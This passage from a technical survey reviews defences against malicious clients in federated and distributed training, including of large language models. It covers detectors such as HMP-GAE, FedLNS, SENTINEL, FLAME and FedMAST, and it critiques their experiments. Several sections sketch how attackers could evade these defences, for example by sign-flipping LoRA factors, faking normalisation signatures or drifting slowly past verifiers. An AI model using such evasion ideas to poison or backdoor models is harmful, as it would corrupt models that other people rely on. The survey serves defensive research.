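Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, do train a network. Their detector, HMP-GAE, places clients in a hypergraph, whose links (hyperedges) can join more than two points. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server multiplies out each client's LoRA factors to get the change in the weights. A network turns this change, together with the client's embedding from the previous round, into a short vector.
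2. Each client forms a hyperedge with its nearest neighbours.
3. Each hyperedge averages its members' vectors, and each client then averages the results from all its hyperedges. Trained weights transform the vectors at both steps, and the process repeats over several layers.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct from the final vectors which clients belong to which hyperedge and which are neighbours.

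The suspicion score $\zeta_k$ combines the two reconstruction errors with the distance between the client's current and previous embeddings. The server divides each of the three by the round's median, then sets the client's weight in proportion to

$$p_k\, e^{-\zeta_k/\tau}$$

where $p_k$ is its share of the data and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls. If $\tau=1$, five honest clients score 1 and two attackers score 5, the attackers' combined weight falls from 29% to 0.7%. But the score measures how irregular a client's position is, not how much harm it does. Attackers who always resemble one another might be easy to reconstruct.

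The experiments used seven clients, two of them malicious, and two small models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The clients trained the models to sort news articles and questions by topic. One of the alternatives, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of clients whose past updates point in similar directions. These are the accuracies, averaged over 50 rounds:

| Task and model | MultiKrum | FoolsGold | FLTrust | HMP-GAE without message passing | HMP-GAE |
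|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen 2.5 | 85.68% | 88.00% | 87.47% | 88.58% | 88.95% |
| News, Llama 3.2 | 89.16% | 89.63% | 90.23% | 91.15% | 91.44% |
| Questions, Qwen 2.5 | 54.13% | 60.40% | 56.54% | 59.73% | 61.12% |
| Questions, Llama 3.2 | 62.52% | 65.51% | 64.64% | 66.28% | 66.54% |

HMP-GAE's lead over the best alternative is only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the paper gives no error bars. It also gives no results without attackers or without a defence, so it is unclear how much damage the attack could do. The clients' weights are more informative. On the news task, HMP-GAE reduced both attackers' weights to almost zero and kept all five honest clients, while FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers but nearly excluded one honest client.

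The attackers could see the shared model but not the honest clients' data, and they did not know about the detector. They limited how far they moved the adapter. The paper does not name the attack used in its experiments.

An attacker who did know might exploit the fact that the server checks the products of the factors but averages each factor separately. If two of seven clients reverse the signs of both factors, their products stay the same and look like those of honest clients. With equal weights, each averaged factor falls to about 3/7 of its proper size, and the product of the averages falls to about 9/49, or 18%. The experimental section describes the detector's input as the factors themselves, which would make this attack easy to spot.

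### FedLNS uses only the normalisation layers

Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. These layers hold very few of a model's parameters, about 0.004% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) judges a client's update using only the changes in these parameters, which serve as the client's signature.

The server keeps the latest signature of every client it has seen. For each parameter, it computes the median $m$ of the stored values and the median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median distance from $m$. It then converts a client's value $s$ into

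$$z = \frac{s-m}{d}$$

Suppose the stored values for one parameter are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the client at 0.9 gets a $z$ of 7. If $z$ were computed from the mean and standard deviation instead, it would be less than 2, because the extreme value inflates both.

The server then uses Gaussian mixtures to decide whether the round's clients form one group or two, with a criterion that penalises the extra parameters of a second group. If they form one group, it keeps every client; otherwise, it keeps the group whose typical $z$ is closer to zero.

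Li, Park and colleagues trained three kinds of language model from scratch with 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The malicious clients substituted random words or word fragments for all those the model was supposed to predict. With 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS's perplexity was 4% to 12% lower than that of the best of six alternatives when clients had similar data, and 6% to 19% lower when they didn't. For the GPT-style model with similar data, raising the malicious share from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 3% with FedLNS, 15% with FLAME, 17% with MultiKrum and 28% with plain averaging. But that model's perplexity was above 1,200 even without attackers, which is far too high for a useful language model.

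FedLNS needs time to collect signatures, so by default the shared model doesn't change until the server has seen half of the clients, which takes about seven rounds with these settings. Starting sooner is risky. When 40% of clients were malicious, waiting for three quarters of the clients instead of starting at once lowered perplexity by 11% to 75% over the first ten rounds of actual training.

The attackers did not use any knowledge of the defence. Li, Park and colleagues explicitly exclude clients that imitate honest signatures or return under new names. Imitation looks easy, because a malicious client could train one model honestly and another maliciously, then send the malicious model with the honest model's normalisation parameters, which would give it an honest signature. Signatures also can't distinguish clients when LoRA leaves the normalisation layers frozen, as it usually does,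 because every client's signature is then zero.

### Whether the trained network earns its cost

Nobody has tested these three designs against one another, and their tasks differ too much to compare the published numbers. HMP-GAE's small gains are the only direct evidence here that a trained network helps. Without message passing, HMP-GAE did worse in one of four settings than FoolsGold, which needs no training.

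HMP-GAE may also scale badly. For Chen and colleagues' Llama 2 adapters, multiplying out the factors would give about a billion numbers per client. A first layer that reduced them to eight values would need about 8.6 billion weights, more than Llama 2 has. Using the factors directly would cut the input to 16.8 million numbers, but identical updates could then look different because different factors can have the same product.

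A detector's measurements seem to matter more than whether it learns. FLAME, FreqFed and FedGraph all use HDBSCAN, but on different inputs. Chen and colleagues also ran it on updates compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. With those inputs, the insult backdoors succeeded on 25% to 78% of triggered prompts, compared with none when HDBSCAN used the graph measurements.

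A learned detector could still be worthwhile if it were harder to fool than a few fixed measurements. Testing that would require attackers who know how the detector works, and the HMP-GAE experiments had none. Safe-FedLLM, which *FedLNS* describes, trains a classifier on labelled honest and malicious LoRA updates, so it may miss new kinds of attack, as may the classifier of Quan and colleagues.

### SENTINEL checks signals between layers

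The designs above assume that every participant can hold the whole model. Volunteers who train a large model over the internet may each hold only a few layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Each worker sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage, and sends gradients to the previous stage during the backward pass. Krum cannot check these signals because they are not different versions of the same update. A corrupted signal also distorts everything downstream, so honest workers in later stages may appear malicious.

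Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations $h$ from the $n$ workers at a stage:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} h_t^{(r)}$$

with $\beta=0.9$. It does the same for gradients with $\beta=0.8$. The verifier measures how far each worker's signal is from the previous average in four ways, including the average absolute difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any of the four distances $\Gamma$ satisfies

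$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3-q_1)$$

where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the quartiles of recent accepted distances. The usual value of $k$ is 1.5, and SENTINEL adjusts it to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the verifier flags distances of at least 1.45 or at most 0.55.

Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A distance 100 times over the threshold leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a worker, it also signals the later verifiers not to flag their own workers for that batch.

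Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly trained a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers. In 16 of 24 tests with a single type of attack on one dataset, the F1 score was above 90%. Results were weaker elsewhere:

| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 12 attacks on activations, one at a time | 88–100% |
| 12 attacks on gradients, one at a time | 86–100% in eight, 0% in four |
| Mixed attacks on three datasets | 87–90% |
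| Four activation attacks, 256 workers | 41–100% |
| Four activation attacks, 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers | 0–100% |
| Mixed activation attacks, 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | 80% |

In the four gradient tests with a score of 0%, the attackers reversed the signs of some or all values. The final loss rose from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. A loss of 3.99 means a perplexity about 19% higher than a loss of 3.82, though Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the effect of undetected attacks limited.

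Their theory supports a limit of this kind. If fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious and the threshold $\tau$ is fixed, training converges to a region around a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), and the region's size is proportional to $\tau$. The theorem does not strictly cover the real system because its threshold changes.

A second result concerns the honest majority. If the server assigns workers to $p$ stages at random, $d$ to each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ as long as the total number of malicious workers is at most

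$$\frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

For the main experiment's 16 stages of eight workers and $\epsilon=0.05$, this limit is negative, so the result guarantees nothing. The limit is 19 attackers among 256 workers with 16 workers per stage, and 528 among 1,600 with 100 per stage. The experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

One test used attackers who knew the method and the value of $\beta$. They kept their own running average and sent signals that drifted from it towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught them all with no false alarms. However, this attack was strong enough to ruin training when the signals went unchecked (final loss 7.78). A more patient attacker would reduce the drift until it escaped detection, and Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test one.

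SENTINEL needs the running average. When it compared workers only with the current average, its F1 score against delayed activations fell to 37.5%. Having a second worker repeat every computation would catch all the attacks but halve the training speed. SENTINEL avoids this slowdown by relying on trusted verifiers, honest workers in the first and last stages, and a warm-up of 1,000 steps without attackers. It doesn't address backdoors or attacks on the step that averages parameter gradients across copies of the model.

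### Gauntlet pays contributors for lowering the loss

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, let anyone join without approval. Their system, Gauntlet, ran on the Bittensor blockchain and paid contributors in tokens. Each contributor trained a copy of the whole model, and a validator scored update $\Delta$ by how much it lowered the loss $L$ on randomly chosen data $D$:

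$$\text{score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a step size smaller than the learning rate. If the loss is 3.000 before the step and 2.998 after it, the score is 0.002. The scores varied a lot from round to round, and the validator could test only five contributors at a time, so it ranked them by score and fed only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

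A contributor could earn a good rating by copying another contributor's update. To prevent this, the validator assigns each contributor its own data and checks whether the update helps more on that data than on a random sample. It keeps a running average $\mu$ of the outcomes, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no, and multiplies the rating by $\mu$. Copied updates help equally on both, so the copier's $\mu$ stays near zero. The validator also cuts $\mu$ by a quarter each time a contributor's update is late or badly formatted, or its model is more than about three steps out of date, so five failures in a row leave 24% of the original $\mu$.

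Only the 15 highest-scoring contributors affect the model. The system scales their updates to equal length, averages them, and keeps only the sign of each parameter's change. Every parameter then moves by the same amount, so no contributor can cause a large jump by sending a large update. But keeping only the sign can amplify small differences. If 14 honest contributions to a parameter add up to 0.01, an attacker who sends −0.02 reverses the direction of that parameter's full-sized step.

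The live run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2% on three standard benchmarks, compared with 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% for a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Training with open participation can therefore produce a useful model, but the run does not show how well Gauntlet resists attack, because nobody knows how many participants were malicious or what they tried.

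Lidin and colleagues simulated one contributor who had fallen three steps behind and another who used twice as much data, and the ratings separated both from an ordinary contributor. They did not simulate a deliberate attacker. They acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that a bad update can do damage before the contributor's rating falls.

A backdoor could exploit the first weakness, because a contributor who trains properly on the assigned data and adds some triggered examples may still lower the ordinary loss, pass the copying check and rank among the top 15. Gauntlet also isn't fully decentralised. The validator with the most tokens at stake publishes the list of those 15 and the saved models that newcomers start from, so everyone has to trust it.

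## Combining detectors with robust aggregation

Gauntlet ranks contributors, then limits how far any accepted contributor can move the model. A federated learning server can similarly run a detector first, then pass the remaining updates to Krum, the median or another robust rule. The rule may then limit the influence of attackers that the detector missed, but only if the detector has not made this harder.

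### When filtering helps

Suppose six of 20 clients are malicious, a share of 30%. A detector that removes four malicious clients and two honest ones leaves two malicious clients among 14, or 14%. A detector that removes one malicious client and five honest ones leaves five among 14, or 36%, and the aggregation rule would have been better off without it. If $m$ is the malicious share before filtering, the share afterwards is

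$$m' = \frac{m \times \text{FNR}}{m \times \text{FNR} + (1-m)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The share falls only if the detector flags malicious clients at a higher rate than honest ones, that is, if $1-\text{FNR} > \text{FPR}$.

Real filters sometimes fail this condition. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, attacked an image classifier with nine malicious clients out of 20. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 43% of triggered images after one round. A filter that clusters updates by the angles between them kept all nine attackers and only two of the eleven honest clients. This raised the malicious share from 45% to 82%, and the backdoor's success to 75%. (The error rates in the paper match its detection accuracy of 10% only if "positive" means honest.)

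Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, measured how many honest and malicious updates several filters accepted over 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round. LGA and BC-Layers are backdoor attacks whose updates are meant to pass as honest, and AlignIns is a detector that compares the directions of updates. The malicious shares after filtering follow from the acceptance rates:

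| Filter and attack | Malicious share before | Malicious share after | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns, LGA | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| MultiKrum, BC-Layers | 10% | 11% | 100% |
| FLAME, LGA | 30% | 23% | 95% |
| FLAME, distributed backdoor | 40% | 11% | 90% |

Filtering can greatly reduce the share of malicious updates and still fail to stop an attack. Under the distributed backdoor, FLAME rejected 84% of malicious updates and 18% of honest ones. But about 0.6 malicious updates per round still got through on average, which over many rounds was enough to implant the backdoor.

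### Who is left after filtering

If an aggregation rule relies on a measurement similar to the detector's, it will probably accept the attackers the detector misses. Suppose each catches 80% of attackers. Only 4% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if they miss the same attackers, in which case the second defence adds nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for updates that pass both, so catch rates measured separately against ordinary attacks can make a combination look much safer than it is.

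Filtering can also remove honest clients. In the five-client example, a detector might reject the honest client whose update is 1.3 because its data are unusual. The mean of the honest updates then falls from 1.075 to 1.0, and no aggregation rule can recover the rejected client's contribution.

A robust rule is most useful when the filter fails, as the FLANDERS pairings showed.

### Preparing for the wrong number of attackers

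Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and filtering makes this number harder to estimate. Suppose a detector removes six of 20 clients. If the server's estimate is then set to zero, on the assumption that the detector caught every attacker, the trimmed mean trims nothing and becomes a plain mean. If the server keeps its original estimate of six, Krum cannot run, because it needs at least 15 clients to tolerate six attackers and only 14 are left.

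Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyzed how underestimating or overestimating the number of attackers affects the error. Let $f$ be the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ the number that the rule is set to tolerate. If $\hat f < f$, the error can be unlimited. Suppose two of the 14 remaining clients each send 1,000 and the trimmed mean is set to tolerate one attacker. It discards the highest and lowest values, so one 1,000 remains and adds about 83 to the average of the 12 values kept.

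If $\hat f$ is too high, the error has a limit, but the limit is worse than necessary. Chen and colleagues proved that the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ must satisfy

$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

With 14 clients and two attackers, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 0.2 if the number of attackers is estimated correctly, 0.5 if the estimate is four and 1.0 if it is six. The cause is the same ambiguity as in the example of 16 zeros and four ones. A rule built to tolerate four attackers must return 0 when ten clients send 0 and four send 1, even if those four are honest. If they are, the mean of the 12 honest clients is 0.33 and the squared error is half the honest variance, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.5.

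Training cannot guarantee a squared gradient smaller than the same fraction multiplied by $G^2$, the persistent disagreement between honest clients. Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing follows the same formula, but with a constant up to 84 times larger.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. These are the resulting accuracies, with heterogeneity set by a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 (strong) or 10 (weak):

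| Assumed number of attackers | No attackers, strong heterogeneity | No attackers, weak heterogeneity | Four attackers, strong heterogeneity | Four attackers, weak heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one when there were four ruined the model, while overestimating by one reduced performance by at most five percentage points. With strong heterogeneity and an estimate of four, the model performed better with four attackers than with none, probably because trimming removed mostly noise instead of honest values when the attackers were present.

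The attackers in this experiment sent large random noise, which a detector would easily catch. Attackers who pass a good detector should do less damage per round, so an underestimate after filtering may be less harmful than the table suggests. This reasoning does not apply to a detector that examines only one layer.

### Hammer and Anvil

Two defences complement each other if each stops the attacks that the other misses. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, turned this idea into a theory of backdoor attacks. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

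$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert$$

Detectors and robust aggregation rules work best against updates that deviate widely. Such updates either stand out as outliers or exceed the aggregation rule's limit on each client's influence.

After aggregation, the server tries to repair the shared model by fine-tuning it on a small clean dataset. This can erase a weakly planted backdoor, but erasing a strongly planted one takes so much retraining that the model may lose accuracy on ordinary images.

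Suppose the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attacker can then succeed only between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If $\delta_1=5$ and $\delta_2=3$, an attack with a deviation of 4 gets past both. If better fine-tuning raises $\delta_2$ to 6, no attack succeeds at any deviation. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences achieves $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$, which would close the gap.

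The theory holds only if a single number describes an attack well enough. But two updates at the same distance from the average of the honest updates can differ in how easy they are to detect and in how well their backdoors survive fine-tuning.

### Results against a fully informed attacker

Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker access to every honest update in the round, the aggregation rule and its settings. They designed attacks on 13 defences but tested them on only seven. They expected the other six to fail in the same way, so their claim to have broken all 13 relies partly on analogy.

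The seven include Krum, FLAME and the fine-tuning step on its own. Multi-Metrics is a detector that scores clients using two kinds of distance and the angle between updates, then keeps the most typical 30%. Norm bounding limits the length of each update. Median of means averages the updates within random groups of clients and takes the median of those averages. A "robust" version repeats this ten times.

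The server had 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning, which was 4% of the training data and slightly fewer than the average client held. Fenaux and colleagues adapted a method that starts with a high learning rate. The method often destroyed federated models until the researchers limited gradient size.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. A defence seems to count as broken once the backdoor works on more than half of triggered images.

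| Defence | Attackers needed, defence alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Robust median of means | 2 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

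A single attacker defeated fine-tuning alone. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images under each of the seven defences used alone. Adding fine-tuning therefore made a large difference for FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics. It did not change the number of attackers needed to break median of means, so clean data at the server does not protect every aggregation rule.

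Fenaux and colleagues call the three best pairs "undefeated", which is generous because the backdoor still worked on more than a third of triggered images with Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy. With eight attackers, FLAME's model reached 80% accuracy without fine-tuning and 75% with it.

The three pairs also limited the backdoor on heterogeneous data and on MNIST, where it succeeded on 12% to 38% of triggered images. Four existing attacks that were not designed to evade the defence had success rates of about 4% or less in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was model replacement against the Krum pair, which succeeded 22% of the time.

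The operator of a real server can't measure a backdoor's success rate, so they need another way to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Choosing the pass with the highest accuracy on clean images kept the backdoor's success rate below 50% in all 12 combinations of pair and number of attackers.

Fenaux and colleagues tested a "fully informed" attacker against a detector or aggregation rule followed by fine-tuning, but they reused attacks built for the detector or rule alone. They argue that the best attack on this first defence is also the best attack on the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the first defence accepts. This follows if deviation is all that matters, but an attacker might find an update with the same deviation whose backdoor survives fine-tuning better.

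The attacker's listed knowledge also doesn't include the server's clean images. Attackers with such access defeated Kim and colleagues' detector, so the most important missing test is an attack that anticipates the fine-tuning. The experiments support the conjecture for the attacks tried but don't prove it.

None of the seven defences is a learned detector. Six use fixed calculations with lengths, distances, angles or medians, and the seventh retrains the shared model without assessing any client. The results show that adding a second defence of a different kind can make a detector much more effective, but they don't show whether an autoencoder or a trained classifier would work better than Krum in such a combination.

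### Why FLAME's three steps leave a gap

FLAME combines a detector with robust aggregation. It clusters updates by the angles between them and rejects those outside the main cluster. It then shortens accepted updates that exceed the median length to that length. For example, if five accepted updates have lengths of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 6.0, the longest shrinks to 1.2, a fifth of its original length. Finally, FLAME adds random noise.

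According to Fenaux and colleagues, FLAME's clustering stops updates that point in a very different direction, its shortening step stops very long ones, and its noise stops attacks by a few clients. No step handles small deviations that many attackers share. Breaking FLAME took four informed attackers on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and eight on MNIST, perhaps because the smaller MNIST model leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

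FLAME's later steps may not make up for errors in its clustering. In the experiment by Krauß and Dmitrienko, the backdoor worked slightly more often with all three steps (79%) than with clustering alone. Yet among the defenses paired with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, FLAME had the lowest backdoor success rate. Its steps are useful, but they need to be combined with other defenses to stop attacks that all three miss.

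### Several measurements at once

A server can also combine measurements within the detector, in the hope that hiding from one will expose the attacker to another. MESAS, the detector that Krauß and Dmitrienko propose, compares each client's model with the current shared model in six ways, both for the whole model and for each layer:

- the distance between the two models
- the angle between them
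- how many parameters increased
- how widely the parameter values vary
- the largest change in any parameter
- the smallest change above zero

For each measurement, MESAS splits the clients at the median. It then tests whether the distances from the median have the same mean, variance and distribution on both sides, and checks for values more than three standard deviations out. If it finds no differences or outliers, the server keeps all the clients. Otherwise, it sorts the clients into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the process. The server combines the remaining updates with a plain average, so no robust aggregation rule limits the effect of malicious updates that MESAS misses.

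The table gives the backdoor's success after one round with nine attackers among 20 clients, on a CIFAR-10 model that had already trained for 50 honest rounds:

| Defence | Evenly divided data | Randomly divided classes and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 43% | 77% |
| Krum | 84% | 89% |
| FLAME | 79% | 79% |
| FLTrust | 23% | 82% |
| MESAS | 2% | 2% |

Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried to defeat MESAS with attackers who adapted to several measurements at once. These attackers could match honest clients on distance, angle and the two extreme changes, but this made them detectable by the other two measurements. In a few cases they also matched the variation in parameter values, but accuracy fell sharply. They never matched the number of increased parameters as well, because ordinary training methods cannot optimise a count directly.

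That is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't prove that no such update exists. Fenaux and colleagues expect their attacker to defeat MESAS as it defeated Multi-Metrics, but they did not test this because the code was not public.

Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hundred independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of honest rounds. The tests in MESAS overlap, so this figure doesn't estimate MESAS's false-alarm rate. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that a model trained with MESAS in each of 100 rounds came close to the accuracy of an attack-free run. MESAS took about 24 seconds per round, compared with 0.12 seconds for plain averaging.

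Subramanian and colleagues' FedMAST also uses information from earlier rounds. It summarises each update in 22 statistics and computes three scores from them. The first measures how unusual the statistics are for the current round, the second how abnormal certain pairs of related statistics look together, and the third how unusual the statistics are compared with those of updates the server accepted earlier. FedMAST flags a client if at least two of the three scores exceed their thresholds. A separate score tracks slow changes in the structure of a client's weight matrices from round to round, and can flag a client by itself.

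Different scores caught different attacks. Under LGA, the slow-change score flagged 89% of malicious updates, and no other score flagged more than 1.8%. Under the 3DFed attack, the other scores flagged all malicious updates and the slow-change score flagged none. Removing the slow-change score cut detection under LGA from 99.7% to 30% and raised the backdoor's success rate from 1% to 24%.

Across six attacks, FedMAST accepted between 0% and 8% of malicious updates and rejected between 4% and 24% of honest ones. Backdoor success stayed below 3%. An adaptive attacker who knew how FedMAST works, but not the honest updates or the server's stored history, succeeded on 1% of triggered images. The same attack succeeded on 26% with FLAME and almost 100% with MultiKrum.

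FedMAST had an advantage in these tests because it had already built a history from 50 rounds without attackers. In one test without this history, an attack began in round 1 and succeeded on about 20% of triggered images for two rounds. FedMAST then rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates, but this attack was the simplest of the six.

The false positives were also unevenly distributed. Five of the 100 clients accounted for a third of them, and the server rejected these clients' updates 69% of the time. The shared model may therefore learn little from these clients, even though its average accuracy looks unaffected.

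Subramanian and colleagues report surprisingly high accuracies of 94% to 96% on CIFAR-10 for a network with 0.27 million parameters. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-20 of about the same size, which reached 80% with plain averaging, no attackers and weak heterogeneity. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, perhaps in the model they start from.

### Robust aggregation only under suspicion

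Using a robust rule in every round lowers accuracy unnecessarily if most rounds are honest. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, preparing for four attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points if clients' data differed strongly, and by 2 points if they differed little. A server can avoid much of this loss by using the robust rule only when it detects signs of an attack.

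In a normal round, FedMAST averages the accepted updates. It treats a round as suspicious if, for example, too few clients pass, the accepted group is much further from past behaviour than the rejected group, or the slow-change score flags any client. In a suspicious round, the server takes the median of the accepted updates instead and does not add the round to its history.

It is unclear how much the median contributes. Subramanian and colleagues used it for suspicious rounds in all their experiments, so there is no comparison with averaging. FedMAST accepted no malicious updates under five of the seven attacks, including the adaptive one, so the median could have limited the effect of malicious updates only under the other two.

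Using the robust rule only after an alarm also makes the alarm a target. If an attacker avoids triggering it, the server combines the updates with a plain average. An attacker could also deliberately trigger the alarm to keep the server using the robust rule, with its drawbacks. With FedMAST, frequent alarms would also stop the history from following honest updates as they change during training.

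*SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) combines a learned detector with robust aggregation, which it phases in gradually instead of switching on or off. It summarises each client's update in 11 statistics and fits an isolation forest of 100 trees to the updates from the first three rounds. The forest then gives each update a threat score between 0 and 1, and the server treats a client as malicious if its score is above 0.8. The server also mixes the results of plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Krum, giving the robust rules more weight as the estimated threat rises.

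Khudier and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They report a detection rate of 96.4%, ranging from 94.2% for backdoors to 98.7% for random noise. Accuracy was 94.2%, which is 6.9% higher than with plain averaging. But their system also changes how the clients train, so the gain may not come entirely from the defence.

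The system had only four clients, too few to test the combination properly. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so its guarantee does not apply. The server may exclude at most 40% of clients in a round, which is one client here. All clients must also be honest in the first three rounds, because an attacker's updates would otherwise help define the forest's baseline for normal updates.

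Mixing rules can also let a large malicious update distort the result. If plain averaging keeps a weight of 10% and one of four clients gets an update of 1,000 past the detector, that update adds 25 to the result. The robust rules cannot cancel this, so the mixture is safe only if the weight on plain averaging falls to zero or the server limits the size of updates.

### Whether older rules are enough

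Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the median and the trimmed mean are good enough if the server adds updates of its own. Their method, FoundationFL, needs neither a trained detector nor clean data. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter. These form two extreme updates, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$.
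2. It scores each client by its distance to the nearer extreme:

$$s_i = \min\big(\lVert g_i - g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_i - g_{\min}\rVert\big)$$

3. It copies the update with the highest score, usually half as many times as there are clients.
4. It applies the median or the trimmed mean to the clients' updates and the copies together.

The paper calls the copies synthetic updates, although they are exact duplicates of one client's update. It also describes a high score as a sign of malice, the opposite of how the method uses it.

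In the five-client example, where the honest mean is 1.075, two copies have this effect:

| Rule | Result when the attacker sends 10 | Result when the attacker sends 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Median with two copies | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, $\tau=1$ | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Trimmed mean with two copies | 1.20 | 1.05 |

The copies bring the result closer to the honest mean under the subtle attack but move it further away under the crude one. When the attacker sends 10, the honest client at 1.3 is furthest from both extremes, so the server copies an unusual update. Real models have far more parameters, and the experimental results were much more favourable.

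For both datasets in the table, Fang and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The Trim columns give the share of ordinary test images the model misclassified, and the last column gives the success rate of a backdoor attack with enlarged updates.

| Rule | MNIST error, Trim attack | CIFAR-10 error, Trim attack | CIFAR-10 backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 32% | 83% | 100% |
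| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% | 96% |
| Trimmed mean with copies | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| Median | 23% | 84% | 96% |
| Median with copies | 5% | 24% | 2% |

Without attackers, plain averaging had an error of 5% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, so the copies removed nearly all the damage. On MNIST, the error under attack stayed at or below 12% when up to 45% of clients were malicious. When half were malicious, it rose as high as 64% for the trimmed mean and 27% for the median.

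The method also tolerated a poor estimate of the number of attackers. When the trimmed mean was configured for 30 attackers but only ten were present, the MNIST error was at most 7%. When the server estimated the number of attackers by clustering the updates, the error was at most 8%.

Copies of an honest update reduce the malicious share of updates, much as a good filter does. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, 50 such copies lower that share from 20% to 13%. But 50 copies of a malicious update raise it to 47%, and with 26 or more attackers they would give the attackers a majority.

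The server sometimes seems to choose malicious updates. When Fang and colleagues trained the model on the selected update alone, the MNIST error was 8% without an attack and 91% under two of the seven attacks. Under those two attacks, the full method kept the error between 5% and 7%, so the median and the trimmed mean can evidently tolerate some malicious updates among those selected.

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update but cannot see the copies. However, the server chooses which update to copy with a fixed formula, so an attacker with that information can work out the copies. The two attacks they call adaptive date from 2019 and do not target the way FoundationFL chooses its copies. The convergence proof does not show that FoundationFL would withstand an attack that does, because it assumes that the server generates the added updates from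 clean data, which the real method doesn't have. Nobody has yet tested FoundationFL against an attacker that tries to get its own update copied.

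## How the detectors compare, and how far their tests can be trusted

Every detector relies on something besides the updates it checks, such as clean data, a record of each client or an honest majority. The table lists these requirements for 15 detectors. A "secret" is anything that would help an attacker test an attack in advance or hide malicious changes. The last column gives the result against an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

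| Detector | Clean data | Stable identities | Honest majority | Secret it relies on | What it inspects | Informed attacker |
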